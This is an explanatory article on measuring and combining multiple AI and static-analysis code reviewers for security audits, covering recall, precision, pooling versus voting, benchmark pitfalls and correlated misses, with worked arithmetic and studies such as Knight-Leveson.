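# Combining Several AI Code Reviewers to Audit Security-Critical Software

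## What AI code reviewers produce and how they are scored

An AI code reviewer is a language model, together with its instructions, that reads source code and reports suspected security flaws. Security teams now often run several reviewers over the same code and merge their reports into one list, mainly because different reviewers report different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when the company Echo ran three leading models on the same three open-source projects, only one of the 121 distinct possible flaws left after cleanup appeared in all three models' lists. Microsoft, which runs a panel of models over Windows code, gives two further reasons in *Defense at AI speed* (2026): no single model is best at every stage of an audit, and a suspected flaw deserves more trust if a second model tries and fails to refute it.

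More reports do not necessarily mean more flaws. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, had already run three AI tools on their code, which led to two to three hundred bug fixes in under a year. In May 2026 they received a report from a fourth, Anthropic's Mythos model, listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of investigation, the curl security team accepted only one as a vulnerability. Three of the others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the last was an ordinary bug. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the case in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) and still rated AI reviewers as much better than any older kind of code analyzer.

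### From candidate files to a list of findings

A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can reach and that has a security consequence. In an example from *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), a crash on input that an attacker sends is a vulnerability, because the attacker can take the service down, while the same crash on a malformed internal configuration file is just a bug. The label therefore depends on more than the faulty line, and sometimes on things outside the source code, such as a login check or rate limit elsewhere in the deployment that may already block the attack.

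Static analyzers, the older tool for this job, search source code by fixed rules without running it. They find only what they have been programmed to find, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. Many also need a working build of the software, which is a handicap for projects like curl that can be compiled in countless combinations. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) attributes much of an AI tool's success on curl to its ability to read all the source without a build.

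A language model can also pick up flaws that are hard to write a rule for. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) discusses a login function that returns the same error for an unknown user and for a wrong password. The developer presumably wanted to hide which accounts exist, but the function does an extra calculation for real accounts, so its response time can reveal them. A reviewer has to work out the function's purpose to spot this flaw.

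The model does not do this alone. Around it sits a harness, the software that selects code, supplies context and tools, and collects the findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde used an open-source harness called DeepSec on a production codebase they call Conduit, and their scans went roughly like this:

1. Simple pattern matching picked out about 150 candidate files, casting the net wide on purpose.
2. The model investigated the candidates in batches and wrote up findings, each with a severity, an explanation and the files affected.
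3. In a separate session, the same model re-read each of its findings and marked it true, false, already fixed or uncertain.
4. The researchers' pipeline mapped the surviving reports to root causes, the underlying defects.
5. A model from a different family reviewed each new root cause, and a proof of concept (an input or test that triggers the flaw) had to succeed before it counted.

Galea Curmi and Wilde call step 4 the hardest part of scaling up the study. Two models may describe one defect in different words and point to different lines, and a single report may bundle several defects together. The pipeline therefore split reports into single claims, looked up possible matches by file, line, title and description, and then assigned each claim to a known root cause or opened a new one. Each scan received at most one credit per root cause. Every count of "distinct" flaws, including Echo's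 121, depends on decisions like these.

### Scoring two reviewers

Suppose some code has 10 real flaws. Reviewer A finds 6 of them, reviewer B finds 5, and they have 3 in common.

Recall is the share of the real flaws that a reviewer finds. A finds 6 of the 10 flaws, for a recall of 60%, and B finds 5, for a recall of 50%. Three flaws appear on both lists, so together the reviewers find 6 + 5 − 3 = 8, for a recall of 80%. The gain over A alone comes from complementarity, the flaws that B catches and A misses. Both reviewers miss the remaining 2 flaws, and merging their lists cannot recover these shared misses.

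Jaccard overlap measures how similar the lists are. It divides the number of findings both reviewers report by the number that either reports, which here gives 3/8, or about 0.38. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

If A also reports 4 flaws that do not exist, called false positives, then 6 of its 10 reports are real. Its precision, the share of reported findings that are real, is 60%. This equals A's recall only by coincidence, because recall divides by the number of flaws in the code rather than the number of reports. B has no false positives, so its precision is 100%.

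Counting the false findings also lowers the overlap from 3/8 to 3/12, although neither reviewer has found any more real flaws. A low overlap can therefore mean that two reviewers complement each other or that one of them reports many false findings, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives this warning about its own overlap figures. Galea Curmi and Wilde avoid the problem by counting only confirmed root causes. They also find overlaps as low as 0.35 between two runs of the same model, so some of the difference between two models' lists is ordinary variation between runs.

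There are three standard rules for merging:

- Pooling keeps every finding that at least one reviewer reports.
- Majority vote keeps a finding only if more than half of the reviewers report it.
- Unanimity keeps a finding only if all of them do.

Pooling the findings of A and B keeps the 8 real flaws along with A's 4 false ones, while requiring unanimity keeps only the 3 real flaws that both reported. With two reviewers, a majority vote is the same as unanimity, so a majority rule is only useful with at least three.

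Precision assumes that somebody can settle whether each finding is real. On production code some findings stay open, so Galea Curmi and Wilde use a false-report rate:

(FP + U + B) / (TP + FP + U + B)

TP counts confirmed findings, FP rejected ones, U unresolved ones, and B those whose proof attempt was blocked. If checkers confirm 6 of A's reports, reject 2, leave 1 unresolved and get stuck proving 1, the rate is (2 + 1 + 1)/10, or 4/10. The rate leans pessimistic because some of the unresolved findings may be real, but it also leans optimistic because it covers only findings that survived the model's check of its own work. The standard false-positive rate can't be used here because it divides false alarms by all the safe items in the test, and nobody can count the safe places in a repository.

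### Three kinds of test

**Labelled functions.** The traditional test shows a model one function at a time and asks whether it is vulnerable. Every function has a label, so recall and precision are easy to compute, which probably explains the test's popularity. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, found it in 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed. They also found that for more than 90% of the functions in the most popular datasets, the question can't be answered without outside context. One example is a function that divides by a number its caller supplies. The program crashes if the number is zero, but nothing in the function shows whether any caller can pass zero. Models still scored well on these datasets, as did a simple classifier that saw only word counts, so high scores are poor evidence that a model can find vulnerabilities.

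Newer versions of the test are meant to fix this. Liu and Böhme ask the reviewer for an explanation and give credit only if it matches the known defect, using the advisory, commit message and patch as evidence. They also run the reviewer on the patched function, where it should no longer report that defect. With this method, precision can't be computed automatically, because many of the unmatched findings also look reasonable. Liu and Böhme instead report overhead, the number of findings per matched defect. For A, that would be 10/6, or about 1.7.

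**Reproduction of known vulnerabilities.** The reviewer gets an old version of real software with a documented flaw and must find that flaw. The public benchmark CyberGym has 1,507 such tasks. By default, the model receives the vulnerable code and a rough description of the problem, and must build an input that triggers it. This is closer to confirming a reported flaw than to auditing. Other designs omit the description but give different hints. *HoF-Bench* (2026) names the files to look in, so it measures recall given the right files. It cannot measure precision because every task contains a flaw.

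Any list of known flaws is also likely to be incomplete. Agents tested in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported valid vulnerabilities that were missing from the answer key, including some that were previously unknown. If a benchmark scores such findings as wrong, its measured precision is a lower bound, as *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) acknowledges about its own results. The answer key can also favor the tool that produced it. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) uses the findings of Snyk's own scanner as its reference, so that scanner scores 100% by construction.

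Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who work at Airbnb, built their answer key from the company's own confirmed vulnerabilities. They included a flaw only if it was present just before the fix went in and absent just after. In 40 cases, the model reviews the pull request (the proposed code change) that introduced the flaw, and in 49 it searches a whole repository for a flaw already there. Different models performed best on each task, so a ranking from one may not hold for the other.

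**Open search of live code.** The reviewer gets current software with no answer key, as in the Conduit scans. Only this test resembles a real audit. It can measure how many confirmed flaws a reviewer finds, its false-report rate, its cost, and its overlap with other reviewers. It is also expensive, because a person or a program has to check every finding. *MobileCybench* (2026) automates part of the checking with 495 probes for 13 Android apps. Each probe tests whether an agent has broken a particular security property, so it can catch a flaw that was unknown when the probe was written. The probes still miss flaws that break none of the listed properties.

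### Flaws the model may have read about

Published vulnerabilities are usually documented in a catalogue entry (a CVE), an advisory, the commit with the fix, and often a discussion thread. Language models train on this kind of text, so a model that finds a published flaw may be remembering it, and its measured recall would then be higher than on new code. *RealVuln* (2026) acknowledges that its 26 test repositories were probably in the training data of the models it tested. It partly addresses this by including 120 traps, which are pieces of safe code that a scanner might wrongly flag. The traps help because remembering that a file had a flaw does not help a model avoid flagging the safe parts of that file.

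It is unclear how much contamination affects scores in practice, and direct evidence of an effect is limited. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested whether models could reconstruct commit messages from PrimeVul, a widely used dataset of vulnerable functions, and none could reconstruct any. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, found no measurable advantage from contamination on 834 Linux kernel samples. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference in reasoning errors on flaws collected after the models' training. But these studies all used labelled code samples. Remembering an advisory should help most in reproduction tasks, where the goal is to reproduce the flaw it describes, so I don't think these studies rule out contamination in CyberGym-style scores.

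It is safer to test on flaws that have not been made public. Microsoft used a private practice driver with 21 planted vulnerabilities, which made it possible to count both misses and false alarms, although the flaws were artificial. Conduit's source code was public, but its vulnerabilities had not been disclosed when the scans ran.

### Why nobody knows recall on live code

Recall can't be calculated without the total number of flaws, which in live code is unknown and is what the audit is meant to help establish. A reviewer that reports nothing may still have missed flaws. On August 24, 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security had nothing more to report in curl. Within days, the security company AISLE had discovered six more vulnerabilities there, according to Fort in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. AISLE sells a rival reviewer and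 published this account itself, but the general point holds whether or not its product is better.

A common substitute is to divide by the number of defects that any reviewer found. In the Conduit study, the best model found 60% of the 265 security root causes identified across 48 scans. Its true recall can only be lower, because the 265 exclude any that every scan missed. Later parts of the study confirmed 65 more defects, including ordinary bugs, that none of the 48 scans had reported.

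Another approach estimates the total number of vulnerabilities with a method biologists use to count animals. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes it for software. One team reviews the code, and a second team searches the same code before anything is fixed. The estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the number of vulnerabilities both found. A and B found 6 and 5 vulnerabilities, with 3 in common, so the estimate is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, which is the true total. Researchers have started applying the method to language models, and *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a tool that uses it to estimate how complete an AI audit of a web application is.

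The estimate in the example equals the true total because A finds 60% of all the flaws and also 60% of B's, so B finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that A found it. If B's 5 flaws were instead the easy ones and A found all of them, the estimate would be 6 × 5 / 5 = 6. A would appear to have found every flaw, but 4 would remain undetected.

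## Combining yes-or-no verdicts by vote

The simplest way to combine reviewers is to ask each one whether the same piece of code is vulnerable and count the answers. Researchers tested this first on static analyzers and more recently on language models. Pooling helps static analyzers a lot, but voting makes them much worse. Voting helps language models a little in some tests and not at all in others.

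The measured gain from voting depends on the baseline. Suppose three models score 50%, 50% and 62%, and their combined verdicts score 60%. That is 6 points above the models' average but 2 points below the best model, so a team that already runs the best model would pay for two more and get a worse result. Some published gains hold only against the average model.

### How a threshold works

Suppose five reviewers label the same function. The combining program counts the "vulnerable" labels and flags the function if the count reaches a threshold k. With k = 1 this is pooling, with k = 3 it is a majority vote, and with k = 5 it is unanimity. Raising k can remove flags but never add them, because a function that meets a higher threshold also meets every lower one. The purpose of raising k is to remove false positives, but it also removes flags on real flaws, which lowers recall.

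How far recall falls depends on how good the reviewers are. Suppose that each of n reviewers catches a given flaw with probability p, and that their hits and misses are independent. The chance that at least k of them catch it is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i reviewers out of n. If three reviewers each catch 60% of the flaws, pooling catches 94%, a majority vote 65% and unanimity 22%. If they each catch only 30%, pooling catches 66%, a majority vote 22% and unanimity 3%.

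A majority vote has better recall than a single reviewer only when the reviewers catch more than half of the flaws. Voting makes recall worse when they catch less than half. By the same arithmetic, voting usually reduces false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of safe functions, their majority vote wrongly flags only about 3%. These figures are a rough guide because real reviewers are not independent, but the cutoff at one half explains a surprising amount of the evidence.

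### Static analyzers do better pooled

Most static analyzers are well below one half. Algaith, Nunes and colleagues (2018), in *Finding SQL Injection and Cross Site Scripting Vulnerabilities*, ran five free analyzers for the web language PHP (phpSAFE, RIPS, WAP, Pixy and WeVerca) on plugins for the website software WordPress. They looked for SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Each vote was on a single line of code, which counted as vulnerable if it passed unchecked outside data to a sensitive function, such as one that runs a query. There were 647 vulnerable lines and 6,179 safe ones for SQL injection, and 4,349 vulnerable lines and 19,895 safe ones for cross-site scripting.

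The average tool caught 25% of the SQL injection flaws and 33% of the cross-site scripting flaws. The best tools caught 59% (phpSAFE) and 66% (RIPS). Combining all five gave the following recall at each threshold:

| Votes needed (of 5) | Recall, SQL injection | Recall, cross-site scripting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 91% | over 99% |
| 2 | 21% | 43% |
| 3 (majority) | 9% | 15% |
| 4 | 4% | 6% |
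| 5 (unanimity) | 0% | 0.3% |

Accepting a warning from any one tool beat the best single tool by a wide margin, but requiring a second vote removed most of the gain. Algaith and colleagues also tested every pair, trio and quartet of tools, and no majority vote in any of them matched the best single tool. The highest recall from a majority vote was 19% for SQL injection and 34% for cross-site scripting.

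phpSAFE and RIPS show why. On cross-site scripting, phpSAFE caught 2,056 flaws and RIPS caught 2,880, but only about 750 were the same. A pool of the two therefore caught 96% of the flaws, while a rule that required both to agree kept 17%. The complementarity that makes a pool valuable is exactly what a vote throws away. Analyzers probably complement each other this well because experts write their rules by hand, as *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) describes, and different experts write different rules.

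Pooling produces more false positives, but the increase in this test was modest. On SQL injection, the pool of five wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the safe lines, compared with about 0.2% for a majority vote. Switching from pooling to a majority vote would have removed around 135 false alarms but also discarded around 530 real flaws.

The recall figures, including the 99% for cross-site scripting, are too high. Nobody knew all the flaws in the plugins, so the researchers compiled a list from a public vulnerability database and the flaws that the five tools reported and a person confirmed. In the full dataset, the tools' own reports cover 4,935 of the 4,944 known cross-site scripting flaws, so a pool of the same tools could hardly score below 99%. The researchers also left out every file that any of the five tools failed to process, and RIPS alone failed on 2,179 files. The comparison between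 pooling and voting is still valid because both were scored against the same list.

Adding more tools to a pool doesn't always help, either. *An empirical study on combining diverse static analysis tools*, by Nunes, Medeiros and colleagues, tested all 31 possible selections of the same five tools, including single tools, on the same 134 plugins. It ranked the selections for four kinds of project, using a different score for each. The projects range from business-critical software, where a missed flaw is the worst outcome, to low-budget software, where nobody has time to chase false alarms.

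On the business-critical plugins, phpSAFE and WAP together found 65 of the 75 known SQL injection flaws, and the other three tools found none of the remaining 10. On the low-budget plugins, WAP on its own ranked first for cross-site scripting. It reported 62 real flaws and 3 false ones, while the best pool of tools reported 543 real ones and 117 false. WAP scored 0.835 and the pool 0.822 because the metric penalizes false positives so heavily that missing 89% of the flaws had little effect.

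Nunes and colleagues repeated the exercise on about 20,000 tiny synthetic PHP programs, and a single tool was the best choice in most cases. In the most demanding category, pooling still had the highest recall, finding 81% of the SQL injection flaws, but it reported 2,072 false positives along with those 355 real flaws. The best single tool was often Pixy, which was last updated in 2007. Pixy can't properly handle modern object-oriented PHP, but most of the synthetic programs don't use it. On the real plugins, Pixy was almost never worth including. How well a ranking of combinations applies to a team's code therefore depends on how closely the test code resembles it.

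### Known flaws in C programs

It is fairer to test tools on flaws that were found without them. In 2022, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, ran six analyzers on 27 open-source projects with 1.15 million lines of code and 192 documented vulnerabilities. Five were free (Flawfinder, Cppcheck, Infer, CodeChecker and CodeQL), and the sixth was a commercial product they did not name.

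They scored the tools on whole functions, in four ways. In the most lenient version, a tool got credit for a flaw if it flagged at least one affected function for any reason. In the strictest, it had to flag all the affected functions and name the right class of flaw. The commercial tool was the best single analyzer throughout, finding 53% of the flaws under lenient scoring and 20% under strict scoring. The best pools, which used five of the six tools, reached 70% and 31%.

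These gains of 17 and 11 percentage points are more meaningful than most figures in this literature because they are measured against the best single reviewer. (The paper's introduction gives the gain as 21 to 34 percentage points, but those are the numbers of additional flaws.) Only 223 of the 55,203 functions contained documented flaws, and the pool flagged 15 percentage points more functions than the commercial tool. That is roughly 8,300 extra functions for 34 more flaws, or about 240 functions to read for each extra flaw. With lenient scoring, a pool that flags thousands more functions will flag some of the flawed ones by luck.

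CodeQL also failed to finish on Binutils, a set of programs with 59 of the 192 flaws, even after more than two weeks. Lipp and colleagues counted it as finding nothing there, so the pool might have done somewhat better with a working CodeQL. They did not test voting, but going by the plugin results, voting would have done badly, since five of the six tools caught less than half of the flaws even under lenient scoring.

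### Adding language models to the analyzers

Static analyzers and language models work so differently that one would expect them to complement each other. Ramires, Bashir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Friends or Foes?*, using two analyzers and two language models to detect SQL injection in PHP. One model was fine-tuned, meaning it had extra training on labelled examples of the task, and the other only had instructions in its prompt. The tests used 5,185 short programs, nearly all from a public collection run by the US standards agency NIST, plus 27 that the researchers wrote by hand to trip up the tools. They grouped the programs into seven datasets.

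The best combination was a prompted language model, a fine-tuned language model and one analyzer. The language models caught flaws that the analyzer missed, while the fine-tuned model and the analyzer reduced the false positives, which came mainly from the prompted model. If one reviewer's flag is enough to report a flaw, adding a reviewer can never remove a false alarm, so the reduction must come from requiring some agreement or from leaving out the prompted model.

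Ramires and colleagues report their gains in F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. Combining reviewers raised F1 by 17 to 60% on average, and in one case from 6% with a single reviewer to about 100%. It is unclear from the abstract whether the average gain is over the best single reviewer. The jump from 6% is weak evidence on this question because 6% is a very low score. In the largest of the original datasets, 101 of 3,690 programs are vulnerable, and a reviewer that flagged every program would get an F1 of about 5%.

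A score near 100% is also a reason to doubt the test. The programs are small and cover one type of flaw, and most come from three test suites that vary only a few elements: where the input enters, how the code cleans it, and which function runs the query. A model that learns those elements can score very well and still be bad at auditing a real application.

### Voting among language models

Published ensembles of language models tested on labelled code use models released between about 2020 and 2024, some of them tiny by current standards. Their scores are too dated to show what reviewers can find now. How voting changes the scores is still informative, because the arithmetic of voting has not changed.

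Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to label C and C++ functions. In one experiment, they trained five copies of each model on different random samples of the training data and let the copies vote, a method known as bagging. On the Devign dataset, where close to half of the functions are vulnerable, the single models caught about two thirds of the vulnerable functions, and voting raised recall for all five models. On ReVeal, where only about one function in ten is vulnerable, the single models caught 25 to 31% of the vulnerable functions, and voting lowered recall for all five. The cutoff at one half predicts this pattern, which held whether the team counted votes or averaged the copies' probabilities.

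Zibaeirad and Vieira (2025), in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, test the voting threshold with a system called DVDR-LLM. It gives the same code to ten models from the Llama, CodeLlama, Gemma and Mistral families and flags it if enough of them judge it vulnerable. The test code came from the Linux kernel. For each documented flaw, the models saw the code from just before the fix, labeled vulnerable, and from just after, labeled safe.

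With a threshold of seven votes out of ten, the ensemble correctly flagged 179 vulnerable samples and correctly cleared 136 fixed ones. The smaller Llama 3 model correctly flagged 286 and cleared 17, while the larger one flagged 88 and cleared 210. The two counts add up to between 298 and 320 for each of the ten models, and to 315 for the ensemble. The models seem to have differed mainly in how readily they answered "vulnerable", and hardly at all in how well they could tell vulnerable code from fixed code.

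The headline result of DVDR-LLM is a gain of 10 to 12 percentage points in accuracy with a threshold of six votes. This is over the average of the ten models, and the average model was right 48 to 50% of the time on a test where flipping a coin gets 50%. Against the best single model the picture is mixed:

- On flaws within one function, the ensemble's F1 was 59.4 and the best single model's was 60.0.
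- On flaws that span several functions in one file, it was 63.2 against 65.2.
- On flaws that span several files, it was 67.2 against 62.5, a real gain.

With a threshold of six votes, the ensemble beat the best single model on accuracy in all three groups, by 5 to 10 points. Zibaeirad and Vieira chose that threshold after comparing results at thresholds from 30% to 80%, which favors whatever threshold happened to do well on this data. The advantage also seems fragile. The accuracy and F1 figures come from a version of the question that names the suspected type of flaw. On that version, a threshold of seven votes gave 292 correct answers, the same as the weakest single model, while the best single model gave 305. An advantage this sensitive to the threshold is not a sound basis for a security process.

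A vote threshold can discard a real flaw that few models notice. In the kernel's ext4 file system, for example, the code misread the sizes of some files, so a malformed directory could tie up the processor. Two of the ten models flagged the flaw, so any rule that requires three or more votes would miss it.

One way around this is to give some voters more weight than others. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on three views of the same C or C++ function: the plain source code, a tree of its grammatical structure, and a graph of the order in which its steps can run. The source-code model was the best single reviewer, with an F1 of 0.73, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.75. A rule that flags a function if the source-code model flags it, or if both of the others do,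 had a reported F1 of 0.78.

The hybrid rule's reported F1 of 0.78, however, is inconsistent with the other reported figures if they describe the same model on the same test. For 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions, the same even mix as in the test, the source-code model's reported precision and recall imply that it flags 74 vulnerable functions and about 29 safe ones. The hybrid rule keeps all of those flags and adds some, so it must wrongly flag at least 29 safe functions, but its own reported precision and recall imply only about 24. If its reported recall of 0.79 is correct, its F1 can be at most about 0.76, barely better than the plain majority vote.

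The most applied of these experiments concerns smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain and can't be changed after release. *LLMBugScanner*, a system from Georgia Tech, combines the votes of five fine-tuned models and gives the stronger ones more weight. *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025) describes two rounds of training, first on 775 labelled contracts and then on 28 contracts with officially catalogued flaws. The test used 108 real contracts with catalogued flaws, and a model got credit if the known flaw was among its five most likely answers.

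According to Help Net Security's *LLMs work better together in smart contract audits*, the weighted vote got about 60% of the contracts right, roughly 19% better than the "individual baselines". The article says the ensemble improved on every single model, but it's unclear whether the 19% gain is over the best one. Results were mixed when only the top answer counted. The ensemble still struggled with types of flaw that had few training examples, because all five models were weak on them, and about 10% of the models' outputs contained invented flaws. The 28 training contracts were a quarter of a larger catalogued set. If the 108 test contracts came from that set too, the models may have seen some of them in training.

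### Learning how to combine

Researchers can also train another program to weigh the reviewers' answers instead of fixing a threshold. Sun and colleagues tried several forms of this alongside simple voting. Stacking feeds the verdicts of all five models to a small classifier that learns which to rely on. Their own gated version also takes the code as input and predicts which model is best suited to it. Boosting trains a single model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the examples it got wrong, and then combines the successive versions in a weighted vote.

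The table compares F1 scores. On BigVul, the third dataset, the task was to name the type of flaw from 43 options.

| Dataset | Best single model | Stacking, five different models | Gated, five different models | Boosting, one model (StarCoder2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 61.1 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 64.2 |
| ReVeal | 35.2 | 32.7 | 36.3 | 40.3 |
| BigVul | 49.5 | 49.3 | 51.5 | 53.7 |

Mixing five different models with a gate beat the best single model by 1 to 2 points. Stacking won on one dataset and lost on the other two, even with the best of four classifiers chosen for each dataset. Combining successive versions of a single model beat both mixtures on all three datasets. On these datasets, extra training on the hard examples helped more than mixing different models, which counts against the assumption that an ensemble's benefit comes from using models from different developers.

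A learned combination can also have high accuracy while missing most vulnerabilities. On ReVeal, one stacking classifier had an accuracy of 90.4%, higher than any single model, but caught only 12% of the vulnerable functions. About 90% of the functions in ReVeal are safe, so a program that never flags anything would be about as accurate.

Sun and colleagues motivate their work by observing that models disagree a lot, which they take as a sign of complementary strengths. But models can also disagree because they are guessing. When Sun and colleagues saved one model at five points in its training, the five versions disagreed on 1,683 of the 2,732 functions in the Devign test. The versions shared the same training data, and single models were right only about 60% of the time, so a good part of this disagreement was probably guessing.

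### Picking a different model for each job

*Large language models for vulnerability detection* (Kouliaridis, Karopoulos and Kambourakis, 2026) compared 11 models on code for Android apps, smart contracts and internet-connected devices, and none was best on all three. A team could therefore choose one model per task instead of combining several.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. To save computing costs, the researchers ran only two of the models (Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3) on all four datasets. They ran the other nine only on an Android dataset they had built themselves. Those nine include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the study covers older models despite its recent date. Still, other comparisons support the same conclusion, including the one at Airbnb, where one model was best at reviewing code changes and another at searching whole repositories. This could be a reason to pool models,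 or to test a few on one's own code and keep the best. It does not justify voting, because a vote would discard any flaw that only one specialized model can find.

### What a labelled function leaves out

All of these experiments need a correct label for every item, but the labels are often wrong. Zibaeirad and Vieira label code as vulnerable before a fix and safe after it, but they acknowledge that a fix may include unrelated changes. The "safe" version may also contain undiscovered flaws. In LVDAndro, one of the Android datasets that Kouliaridis and colleagues used, vulnerability scanners assigned the labels, so a high score there partly measures agreement with the scanners.

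Wrong labels matter more for ensembles than for single models because the gains from voting are so small. If 10% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong, a perfect reviewer scores 90%, and a two-point gain can come entirely from matching the wrong labels. Fine-tuning makes this worse. Sun and colleagues and Grasso and colleagues trained their models on one part of a dataset and tested them on another, so all the voters learned the same labelling habits and may agree because of them.

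Voting also can't supply missing context. Risse and colleagues found that most functions in the popular datasets can't be judged without code from elsewhere, so ten models that see only the function often have to guess. Combining their guesses gives a steadier result, which improves the score on a dataset but doesn't help determine whether the function is vulnerable. An auditor, or an AI reviewer with access to the repository, would read the missing code.

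The mix of vulnerable and safe code is also unrealistic. Grasso and colleagues tested on equal numbers of each, and warn that the real false positive rate could be higher. About 5% of the functions in their source dataset are vulnerable. If their hybrid rule kept its reported recall and false positive rate on that mix, only about 15% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable, compared with 77% in the test.

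Finally, a vote needs a shared list of items on which every reviewer gives a verdict. Labelled datasets have one, as do the analyzer studies, which record a "no" for every relevant line that a tool did not flag. An audit of a live codebase has no such list. If a reviewer reports nothing about a function, it may have found the function safe or never opened the file, and a threshold rule counts both as votes against the finding. In Echo's open-ended search, a unanimity rule would have discarded all but one of the possible flaws.

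## Why separate reviewers miss the same flaws

If two reviewers each miss 40% of the flaws in some code, they will both miss 16% and together find 84%, provided that a miss by one doesn't change the other's chance of missing the same flaw. The voting arithmetic above relies on this assumption. It gave 94% recall for three pooled reviewers because three such reviewers would all miss only about 6% of the flaws. If reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, the pair misses more than 16%.

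Engineers of safety-critical software ran into the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together on only one input in a million.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

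Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each program so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

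Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But they often failed on the same inputs. Given each program's own failure rate, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of these joint failures came from different people making the same mistake. The specification asked whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot about 180. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all occurred in programs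 from both universities, so common teaching doesn't explain them. One explanation they offered is that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everybody.

The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that redundancy still helped in the experiment, where groups of three programs with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

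AI coding agents show the same pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. They requested 69 programs, and 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected. The main cause was a geometry mistake that recurred across agents and languages. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification needed the smallest circle containing them.

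Voting helped here too, but unevenly. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and 68% never failed. The groups that did fail were wrong on about 416 inputs on average and never on more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same few hundred inputs. When two programs in a group make the same mistake, the vote gives the wrong answer.

### Hard flaws and easy flaws

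Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain that programs can fail together even when their programmers work completely separately, if some inputs are harder than others. They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If you pick the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall. The coins don't affect each other, but because they share the condition, both land tails with probability (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26 instead of 0.25.

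Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the same mathematics applies to finding faults. Let m(x) be the probability that a reviewer misses flaw x, and write E for the average over all the flaws. A single reviewer misses a share E[m(x)]. Take two reviewers that are alike, meaning that they have the same m(x) for every flaw, and that work separately. They both miss flaw x with probability m(x)², so the share of flaws that both miss is

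E[m(x)²] = (E[m(x)])² + Var(m(x)) ≥ (E[m(x)])²

The variance, Var, measures how much the difficulty varies from flaw to flaw. Because it can't be negative, multiplying the reviewers' miss rates always gives the lowest possible answer, which is exactly right only if every flaw is equally hard.

Now suppose that each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing each flaw in one half of the flaws and a 70% chance of missing each flaw in the other half. The average miss rate is still 40%. The table shows the share of flaws that every reviewer in the group misses.

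| Group | Easy half | Hard half | All flaws | Simple multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Two alike | 1% | 49% | 25% | 16% |
| Three alike | 0.1% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| Two with opposite strengths | 7% | 7% | 7% | 16% |

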